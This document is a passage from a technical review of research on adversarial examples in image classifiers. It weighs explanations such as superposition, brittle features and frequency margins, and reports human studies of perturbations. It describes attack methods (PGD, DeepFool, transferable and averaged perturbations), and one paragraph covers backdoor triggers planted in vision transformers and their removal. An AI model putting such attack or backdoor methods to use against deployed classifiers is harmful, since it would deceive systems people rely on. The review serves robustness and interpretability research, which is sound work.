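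The correlation falls as the overlap shrinks, as the account predicts. It also fell in a ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33. However, part of the high correlation in the narrowest network follows from its design, because all ten logits depend on the same two numbers. Almost any change that puts "car" ahead of "truck" therefore moves the other eight logits in a similar pattern.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the view. Overlap between the class vectors fell by four-fifths, yet accuracy under attack barely changed. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the narrowest network still classified about 20% correctly under attack, and the widest 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that limited capacity does not explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with the width of the bottleneck and accuracy under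 attack did not. But the figures also suggest that overlap between class vectors does not cause the vulnerability. Overlap seems to affect which other classes a perturbation disturbs much more than whether a small adversarial perturbation exists. Interference in earlier layers, which the bottleneck experiment does not control, could still be the cause.

A bottleneck can also form without a deliberately narrow layer. As the team strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions that a 384-dimensional layer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The 0.14 came from the setting used in the other experiments, so an ordinary version of this network showed little sign of the predicted pattern.

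There is also less evidence about transfer for image classifiers than for the synthetic networks. Retrained vision transformers developed similar overlaps between class vectors on CIFAR-10, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and visually similar classes such as cats and dogs were close together. When training started instead from a network pretrained on millions of other photographs, accuracy approached 100% and the order of the classes differed in every run. It would be useful to test whether perturbations transfer poorly between those pretrained networks, as they should if shared overlaps cause transfer.

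### Robust training and superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions. They trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often each feature appeared, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped where networks stored features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other. Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

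They then trained the same kinds of network on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. The resulting robust networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair the researchers examined closely, the robust network had about half the average interference of the other. Robust networks were often more resistant to perturbations than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlaps are safer than others.

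For real networks, they used ResNet-18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. Nobody can count these models' features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the models' layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its reconstruction error should be higher when more features share space. More robust models had consistently lower error at a given number of active directions.

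Gorton and Lewis took the low reconstruction error as evidence of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But activations that vary along fewer dimensions are also easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. In Stevinson and colleagues' weight-decay experiment, using fewer dimensions was associated with more interference, so a low reconstruction error could even be a sign of more interference.

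Perturbed images also activated more dictionary directions. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the single-step fast gradient sign method. One would expect this if PGD excites many overlapping features. It could also happen because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from ordinary images and needed more directions to describe unfamiliar activations.

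In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects this view with the third and proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its brittle features, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi used the same toy networks but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong, and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none.

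The match is exact, but the design nearly guarantees it. The attacker could make perturbations of length roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's length, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so a perturbation could swamp any weak feature. The networks were also reconstructing their inputs rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" here means only "weak". In photographs, a faint, brittle pattern may still predict the class well, and a network would lose accuracy by dropping it. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy setting only approximates the third view's categories and proposes testing real networks with sparse autoencoders.

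### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and other results confirm that it is not necessary. Networks with random weights have adversarial examples even though they have not learned any features. A linear classifier with a tilted boundary also has them, though it has no hidden layer where features could overlap. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, so interference may be the main cause in one network and hardly matter in another.

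The decisive experiment would change the amount of superposition throughout a real network, keep everything else the same and measure the margins. Gorton and Lewis say that no method for this exists. Their ResNet-18 experiments instead vary the training, and show that robust training changes a proxy for superposition. That would also happen if robust training reduced superposition as a side effect and improved robustness in some other way.

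Superposition lets a small network hold the features of a much larger one. If interference turns out to be a main cause of adversarial examples, removing superposition would make a network more robust but reduce the number of features it can hold. Even in their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues needed adversarial training with perturbations 80% as long as the input to remove superposition completely.

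### Cleaner neurons than expected

Researchers first suspected superposition partly because many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misunderstood these neurons. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, since it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces.

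In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

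These findings do not refute the fifth view, because mixed neurons and superposition are different things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) describes how neurons can be mixed without superposition. If a layer with two neurons stores one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, yet the features are at right angles and don't interfere. Features can also overlap without mixed neurons. Even if every neuron in ResNet-18 had a single meaning, its 1,000 class directions would still have to share 512 dimensions.

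A neuron with one main job can also have the weak side responses that interference depends on. In the example with 400 features, the overlaps were only about 0.1, too small to change the description of what a neuron mainly does. Elhage and colleagues noticed in their toy networks that a neuron's strongest activations could come almost entirely from one feature while its weaker ones were much more mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and worries that understanding neurons one at a time may miss what they do in combination.

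The findings weaken the case that superposition is widespread in hidden layers. Elhage and colleagues had cited InceptionV1's mixed neurons as one sign that their toy-model results apply to real networks. Cammarata, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, says that the evidence for arbitrary packing "was misread" and that neurons mostly group things the network treats as similar.

If that is right, the fifth view may need a different account of what perturbations look like. Gorton and Lewis say that perturbations look like noise because an attack excites many features unrelated to its target. If the overlaps are instead between related features, an attack on "cat" would act mostly through cat-like patterns, some of which a person might recognise.

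## Are the flipping directions the ones the network normally uses?

A perturbation is evidence about what a network has learned only if the network also uses the perturbation's direction to label unaltered inputs. For example, a network could be extremely sensitive to a faint stripe pattern that it doesn't use to recognise dogs in ordinary photographs. Finding that pattern would help an attacker, but it wouldn't show an analyst how the network recognises dogs.

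The five views make different predictions:

- The first view only maps the boundary, so it predicts nothing either way.
- If high dimension and ordinary error explain short perturbations, the flipping directions need no special role in ordinary classification.
- If perturbations act on brittle features, the network uses the same directions on ordinary images and would lose accuracy without them.
- If perturbations exploit defects of one model, removing those directions should cost almost no accuracy.
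- If they exploit interference, a perturbation combines slight changes to many stored features, each of which matters on some ordinary images even if the combination never does.

### Removing the most vulnerable directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, collected DeepFool perturbations for many images and found the directions these perturbations shared most. They then kept only the part of each test image that lay along chosen directions. A fairly small number of the most common directions was enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy. Accuracy rose much more slowly when they added directions starting from the least common. Ranking directions by the curvature of the boundary gave the same pattern.

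Training and test accuracy were nearly identical along the most vulnerable directions and diverged only along the less vulnerable ones. This is evidence that overfitting is not the main source of the vulnerability, at least for the directions that many perturbations share.

Single directions also behaved like crude class detectors. On one CIFAR-10 network, adding one such direction, a mild pattern of diamond stripes, changed the predicted class of a deer image to "frog", and it had much the same effect on other images. As the stripes grew stronger, the "frog" score rose in almost the same way whatever else the image contained. Subtracting the stripes usually worked as well as adding them. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because contrast often reverses in nature, as with a black bird and a white bird against the same sky.

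However, removing vulnerable directions may also erase the object in the picture, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. When the team confined DeepFool to a limited set of directions, DeepFool needed only short perturbations where those directions still showed a recognisable object, and long ones where they did not. A better control would remove directions that hold just as much of the picture but are less vulnerable.

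Jetley and colleagues also tested a common defence that discards fine detail by shrinking each image and enlarging it again. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs of 227 by 227 pixels and perturbations computed on AlexNet without the defence.

| Side after shrinking | Accuracy, unaltered images | Labels changed, original perturbation | Labels changed, 5 times as long | Labels changed, 10 times as long |
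|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no defence) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Even the longest perturbations in the last row were only about 1.5% as long as the image in ℓ2 norm. Discarding detail thus lowered accuracy by nearly ten points and left the network vulnerable in the directions that remained. Resizing alone probably changed some of the labels, since the original perturbation changed more labels at 100 pixels than at 150, even though less of it survived.

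### Margins by frequency

Jetley and colleagues altered the images given to a trained network. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) instead altered the training data and measured how the boundary moved. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where the two classes differed along one direction and the other 99 held only noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify new points perfectly. They then restricted DeepFool to various sets of directions to find the shortest perturbation in each that flipped the classification, and did the same for a linear classifier.

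| Directions the perturbation may use | Median distance, deep network | Median distance, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| Three random noise directions | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| Three random directions out of all 100 | 27.90 | 12.08 |

The boundary was close along the useful direction and far along the others. Neither classifier ignored the noise completely, because in a finite training set some of the noise matches the labels by chance. The choice of directions matters, as the last row shows, because a random direction nearly always points slightly along the useful one, which blurs the contrast between directions the network uses and directions it ignores.

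Nobody knows the useful directions of real photographs in advance, so the team used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns from broad shading to fine texture. They split these patterns into frequency bands and measured the margin within each. For handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the boundary was close in the coarse bands and far away in the fine ones. For CIFAR-10, it was about equally close in every band. The differences disappeared when the team used random directions instead of frequencies.

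The location of the nearby boundary depends heavily on the training data. To test whether networks respond to coarse patterns whatever the data, the team swapped coarse and fine frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results, which look like noise to a person. A ResNet-50 still reached 68.1% accuracy on the swapped ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary one. Its margins had largely swapped too and were now small in the fine bands. The same happened with digits. Explanations based on high dimension or ordinary error do not predict this dependence on the data. CIFAR-10 was not a clear test because its margins were nearly even before the swap.

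In another test, the team removed the finer frequencies from CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on ordinary images scored 93.0% on ordinary test images but only 27.5% on filtered ones. A network trained on filtered images scored 89.7% on ordinary images, and its decision boundary was far from the images in the fine-frequency directions. The first network therefore relied heavily on fine patterns, even though it could have classified almost as well without them. The size of the drop varies with the architecture, as two other networks scored 47.0% and 61.4% on the filtered images. Part of any drop may also occur because filtered images are unfamiliar to the network.

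The filtered training images have no content in the fine bands, so Melamed and colleagues' theorem about empty dimensions predicts leftover sensitivity there. The large margins suggest that little sensitivity remained, perhaps because training included a penalty on large weights.

Boundaries also disappeared and returned as the training data changed. The team trained a network on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images with only coarse frequencies and images with only fine ones. It scored 57.3% on the fine images. After 30 more passes through the coarse images alone, its score on the fine ones fell to 10.0%, which is chance, and its boundary in the fine bands had moved far away. Training on the mixture again restored the boundary and the accuracy.

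A large margin means that the network does not use a pattern, but the pattern may still be useful. Networks trained on ordinary digits had a large margin in the fine frequency bands, yet a network trained on digits without their coarse frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy. Perturbations can therefore show which of several useful patterns a network uses, but they are a poor guide to all the useful patterns in the data.

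### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training increased the margins in every band, most of all in the fine ones. This is surprising for CIFAR-10, because the perturbations in training were almost entirely coarse patterns. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that training on small shifts in some directions can make a network stop using features in others. The robust CIFAR-10 network made little use of fine patterns that the standard one had used, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 82.9%, about ten points below the standard network's. Elimadi's toy networks also lost their weak features under adversarial training.

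An artificial dataset shows how abrupt such a switch can be. The network could separate the classes either by a small gap along one direction or by a pattern of alternating bands along another. When the gap was below 0.2, the network used the bands and almost ignored the gap. Above 0.5, it used only the gap. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, but the networks' margins differed.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues claim that networks create boundaries only along directions that help tell the classes apart, but their data support a weaker claim. Each frequency band contains several directions, so a small margin within a band does not prove that the perturbation found there acts on a useful pattern. The same band could contain both a brittle feature and a defect specific to that network.

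### Brittle parts of visible features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many brittle features are small parts of visible features, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The texture and the dog's outline occur together in ordinary photographs, but a perturbation can alter the texture without altering the outline. On this account, many of the brittle features that matter on ordinary images would be related to the objects people see, rather than being accidents of the dataset.

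To test this, they trained networks on relabelled datasets like those behind the third view and evaluated them on robustified images, in which only robust features should help. If brittle and robust features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance. The table gives the range of their results over four levels of robustness.

| Labels during training | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, robust features only | ImageNet-9, ordinary images | ImageNet-9, robust features only |
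|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Visible features can leak into the random-target results, so the fixed-target results are again the better evidence. They are barely above chance on CIFAR-10 and about twice chance on ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs in nine classes.

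The test also assumes that robustified images contain no useful brittle features. Crawford and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, but they explain those results by suggesting that visible features are made up of brittle parts, which is close to what Springer and colleagues themselves propose.

Springer and colleagues also found that making a network slightly robust makes its features more widely shared with other networks. A standard network correctly labelled 58.3% of images built from another standard network's features, but 79.9% of those built from the features of a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1/16. Targeted perturbations computed on slightly robust networks also transferred to standard networks much more often. A slightly robust network may therefore be a better place to search for directions that many networks use, although the result will not be the standard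 network's minimal perturbation.

### Sensitivity to evidence that is not there

A network can use a direction on many images without using it on the one under study. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, demonstrated this with images in which they knew which part was relevant. Each image had two stacked blocks. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a square with lines through it, which was the same for both classes. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the other half.

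Standard networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square almost never changed their answers. Yet their input gradients were large in both blocks. Adversarially trained networks had large gradients only around the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients also concentrated on the digit. They call the large gradients away from the digit "feature leakage", because they occur where the digit appears in other images.

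A two-number example shows why this happens. Suppose a network adds up the evidence from the top and bottom blocks, with positive values for a 1 and negative values for a 0. An image with a 1 at the top has evidence (1, 0) and a score of 1. The gradient is (1, 1), so the network is equally sensitive to both blocks, although only the top one contributed to the answer. The minimal ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.5, −0.5), which half erases the 1 in the top block and draws a faint 0 in the bottom block.

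Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. In their dataset, the signal appears in one of several possible blocks, and other blocks always contain only noise. Training can converge to a classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block where a signal could appear and zero in the blocks that are always noise. The gradient therefore separates patterns the network uses from patterns it never uses, but it doesn't show which pattern determined the classification of a particular image.

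Shah and colleagues found a related problem in photographs. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and trained new networks on only the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels, those with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. For robust networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. The test is indirect, because it measures what a new network can learn from the pixels rather than how the original network used them. It also examines gradients rather than minimal perturbations, but DeepFool and most other searches follow gradients, so leakage should affect their results too.

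### Brittle features on unmodified photographs

If networks use brittle features on ordinary images, those features should sometimes cause errors even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors by running a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs.

| Which network was right | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
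| Only the standard network | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the robust network | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

The team calls the 2,140 images "jammed" and proposes that brittle patterns in them override the visible evidence. After a filter removed fine detail, the standard network labeled 31.8% of them correctly. With the same filter, its accuracy fell from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both networks had got right. With a stronger filter, its accuracy fell to 23.7% on the images that only it had got right. These results fit the idea that fine patterns help the network on some photographs and mislead it on others.

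But the team selected the jammed images because the standard network got them wrong, so its accuracy on them could only rise. Any disturbance will correct some errors on images close to the boundary. Two standard networks trained from different random weights would also disagree on some images, but the study does not report how many. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the 4.28% comes from brittle features and how much from ordinary variation between networks.

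Other results suggest that the effect depends strongly on the network and image. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the jammed set and added 873. When two architectures were compared, the images jammed for both were typically less than 15% of those jammed for either. This overlap is more than the roughly 2% expected if the sets were random, but it does not suggest that certain photographs mislead every network.

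In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of jammed images onto photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. The standard network gave the jammed image's wrong label to only 0.17% of the combinations, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The misleading patterns therefore seem to work only with the rest of their own image, unlike the diamond stripes, whose effect hardly depended on the image. The photographs may also have been unusually hard to make the network misclassify, since both networks had labelled them correctly.

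The study did not compute perturbations, so it doesn't show that the directions that artificially flip an image's classification are the ones that naturally mislead the network. One could test this by checking whether the shortest perturbation that corrects a jammed image removes the same fine patterns that the filter removes.

### Predicting which images will change

Evidence from standard image classifiers links the directions in which a network is vulnerable to the ones it normally uses, when both are measured over a whole dataset. The network relies on the directions that many perturbations share for much of its accuracy, and margins change when the useful patterns in the training data change. The link is much weaker for one perturbation of one image, because leakage can add patterns that played no part in that image's label and the shortest perturbations are the most likely to exploit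 defects.

A stronger test would remove a single direction found by perturbation and predict in advance which unaltered images will change label. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that removing a direction is practical. They studied networks with a backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding a trigger pattern to some training images so that the network later gives a chosen label whenever the trigger appears. They found a direction for the trigger by averaging the difference in a layer's activations between images with and without it. They then altered the network's weights so that its layers could no longer write along that direction. Over 33 networks, the trigger's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

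That method requires knowing the trigger. For the proposed test, researchers would instead average the change in activations caused by perturbations that move many different images to the same class. Let r be this direction, scaled to length 1, a an unaltered image's activations, and g the gradient of the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival with respect to those activations. Removing r from that layer should reduce the lead by about

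(r·a) × (r·g).

If an image has a lead of 2 and an activation of 3 along r, and its lead grows by 0.8 for each unit along r, removing r should reduce the lead by 2.4 and change the label. An otherwise identical image with an activation of 0.5 along r should lose only 0.4 and keep its label. The researchers would record these predictions for photographs they had not used to find r before altering the network. They would also need to remove comparison directions along which the activations vary just as much, because deleting any large part of a layer's activity can disrupt a network.

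None of the studies above carried out this test. Jetley and colleagues came closest, but they removed many directions at once and measured overall accuracy, not which images changed label. If removing r changed the labels of the predicted images, and removing the comparison directions had much less effect, the network would be relying on r for those images. If r came from a defect, almost no labels should change, much as removing the backdoor direction hardly affected ordinary images. If r came from interference, the changes could be spread over classes whose stored features overlap with r. Repeating the removal in sibling networks, after finding r separately in each, would show whether they rely on it for the same images.

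## Do the perturbations mean anything to people?

Even if a network relies on a flipping direction, an analyst still has to work out what the direction stands for. Perturbations of standard networks usually look like coloured noise. The network may be using patterns that human vision ignores, or the perturbation may contain shapes and textures that people would recognise if other changes didn't hide them.

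### Averaging over many networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that noise specific to each network hides a pattern that many networks share. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they attacked 270 networks, giving each network ten slightly noisy copies, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

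Averaging works because independent noise cancels. Suppose the noise in each network's perturbation is ten times as strong as the shared pattern. Averaging over 270 networks divides the noise by √270, or about 16, which makes it weaker than the pattern.

Recognisable outlines, such as a shark's, appeared in the averaged perturbations. Twelve people labelled each quarter of the averaged perturbations from one iterative gradient attack, choosing among the 20 classes. They named the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not used in the averaging, identified the correct class for 56.0% of the averaged perturbations and 5.5% of those from a single network.

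The averaged perturbations were also stronger. Menn and colleagues rescaled every perturbation to change each colour value by 0.02, about 5/255, and tested four networks.

| Perturbation added to the photograph | Average accuracy of the four networks |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| From a single network | 63.3% |
| Averaged | 13.2% |
| Averaged, only on the object | 32.2–37.0% |
| Averaged, only on the background | 60.6–69.0% |

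The last two rows give the range over three attack methods. Changes to the object did far more damage than changes to the background, although the objects covered less of the images.

However, people recognised the object already in the photograph, not the class that the network switched to. These attacks only had to produce a wrong answer, and adding a faint negative of the shark can do that by fading it. The result is good evidence that networks use the shark's shape, but it doesn't explain why a network gives a particular wrong answer.

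Attacks aimed at a chosen class added clear features only when that class was similar to the original. A hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes. For unlike classes, such as a car and a snake, different networks made different changes, which tended to cancel out. Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features partly explain why networks can learn from perturbed, wrongly labelled images. That is a stretch, because the learning experiments used targeted attacks, and only a few examples here show that such attacks produce recognisable features.

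Averaging also removes whatever is specific to one network, including the defects described in the fourth view. What is removed may be what changes that network's answer, so a readable average can't be taken as an interpretation of any single perturbation.

### Why robust models give clearer pictures

Robust models produce recognisable patterns without averaging. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the input gradients of robust models follow the visible features of an image. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to make simple pictures by repeatedly changing an image to raise a chosen class's score. Engstrom and others also found that year that large perturbations computed on robust models look meaningful. Researchers now call this property "perceptually aligned gradients", and models made robust by randomised smoothing have it too.

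*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains the effect by assuming that photographs lie on or near a surface, called the manifold. A model's gradient has a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. A tiny step perpendicular to the surface changes the output only through the perpendicular part. If such steps hardly change the output, the gradient must lie almost along the surface, and following it changes a photograph in ways that real photographs differ from one another.

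They prove that, for very small Gaussian noise, the share of the squared change in output that comes from the noise's off-surface part equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 4 perpendicular to it, both shares are 16/25, or 64%. Reducing the perpendicular part to 1 lowers them to 10%.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is not obvious why it would favour one part of the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a model needs sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity off the surface doesn't help it fit the training photographs, so training can remove it without making the fit much worse. They support this argument with experiments but do not prove it.

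They also prove that the best possible classifier has zero gradient on any part of an image, such as the background, that carries no information about the class. In a test on handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. A standard network showed the same pattern, but the difference was smaller.

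To test the explanation on photographs, the team trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of robust training at increasing strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder and compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to make noisy images more like real ones. Barely robust networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. As robustness increased, the off-surface sensitivity fell first and the gradients came to resemble the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain training strength, sensitivity along the surface fell as well, and then accuracy dropped steeply and the resemblance declined.

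The experiment's weak point is its estimate of the surface. An autoencoder that compresses images can lose faint patterns, and according to the third view, some faint patterns help to predict the label. Some loss of useful brittle features may therefore be counted as leaving the surface. That would fit with robust models usually being less accurate on unaltered images.

Clear perturbations from a robust model are evidence only about that model. Suppose a standard network tells two kinds of tissue apart by a faint texture, while a robust version uses the shape of the cells. The robust version's perturbations would show cell shapes, a convincing but wrong explanation of the standard network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' measurements suggest that such differences exist, because their robust CIFAR-10 network made little use of fine patterns that the standard one relied on. The same caution applies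 to realistic counterfactual images made with robust models.

### Guessing the network's answer

Another approach is to ask people to guess how a network labelled an altered image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight online experiments with 1,800 people, most of whom had to guess a machine's label. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 meaningless patterns that AlexNet labelled as objects such as "bagel". Given a choice between the network's label and one taken at random from the other patterns, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. If they either recognised the right answer or guessed blindly, they recognised it on about half of the trials.

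The task was harder with all 48 labels shown, but the network's label was still among the five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% by chance. People also agreed with the network when the researchers simply asked them what each pattern was.

Those patterns are not perturbed photographs. Three of the other experiments come closer:

| Altered images | People's choices matched the network's more often than chance |
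|---|---|
| 100 handwritten digits with up to 14% of pixels changed | 73% of images |
| 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner | 100% of images |
| 106 views of 3D objects with a misleading surface texture | 78% of images |

An image counts in this table even if agreement was only slightly above chance. Blind guessing would put about half of the images above chance, so the figures of 73% and 78% are less impressive than they look. All of these changes were also visible. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could identify the target of a perturbation that is spread thinly over a whole photograph and may be too faint for a monitor to display.

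Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the agreement is weak and varies greatly across people and images. They argue that participants make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. For example, an orange blob is easier to match with "bagel" when the alternative is "pinwheel". In five further experiments, they varied the choice of images, the available labels, the attack and the training data. Once they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

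Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated the objection by asking people to choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still favoured the first choice for 71% of the patterns, though that figure is measured against the same generous baseline. Together, the two studies suggest that people can often work out why a network gave an odd label when the image contains a visible clue, but they are poor evidence that people can interpret an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

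### Small biases in what people see

Other experiments do not ask people to think like a machine. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns. Participants chose between two classes, such as dog and cat. The team computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, with an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Colour values could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. The changes were noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally kept the original label.

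As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength the same but removes almost all of its effect on networks. Each participant did the task with up to three pairs of classes, giving 91 combinations of participant and pair. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that, in an experiment with the same design and number of participants, upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than inverted ones did.

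An upright perturbation lines up with the object, though, so it may hide the parts that identify the object. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, about 50 people still made more errors with upright perturbations (13.5%) than with inverted ones (8.9%), which suggests hiding those parts explains some of the effect.

It cannot explain another of Elsayed and colleagues' results. They showed people images that belonged to neither of the two classes they could choose, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were "dog" and "cat". For all three pairs of classes, people picked the targeted class significantly more than half the time. The bias was clear in fast responses but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

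Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations, of 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. They showed people two versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. The table describes three variants of the experiment, with "cat" as the example class. The percentages are 95% confidence intervals over all perturbation sizes, and chance is 50%.

| The two versions shown | People | Chose the version the networks favoured | Possible flaw |
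|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% | The perturbation may just sharpen or blur the cat |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% | One version may look more distorted |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat" or towards a third class | 389 | 55–57% | The question may seem meaningless |

The last design gives the best evidence that the direction of a perturbation matters. People saw the same pair of images but tended to choose differently when asked about the other class, and sharpness or distortion alone would not produce that reversal.

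The bias is real but very small. At 2/255 in this forced-choice design, people chose the predicted version on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If choices were random whenever the difference had no effect, the difference affected 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's. People also made few errors when they labelled single perturbed images, even at 16/255.

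Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. A close resemblance between networks and the brain is a less likely cause, because transformers are structurally less like the visual system than convolutional networks are, yet their perturbations biased people at least as much. In a direct comparison, people preferred the transformers' perturbations, which followed object edges more closely. Some of the shared signal may therefore be ordinary, such as a slightly altered outline.

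Both teams computed their main perturbations on several networks at once. Like averaging, this favours patterns the networks share. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the shortest perturbation of a single standard network, the perturbation most likely to exploit a defect.

### Perturbations from robust models change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects with robust models. They used PGD on standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 to perturb photographs. 119 people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animal classes, including the correct one.

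At an ℓ2 length of 30, perturbations from one robust model led people to choose a class other than the original in about 90% of their answers. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length from the standard model had almost no effect. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, also at a length of 30, made people no more likely to choose that class. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

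People could always choose the original label from the nine options, so educated guessing is unlikely to explain their answers. But these perturbations are large. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each image, would change every value by about 20/255. That length is also nearly a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because random noise of the same length doesn't change people's answers. This standard is lenient because random noise rarely forms a pattern that people look for.

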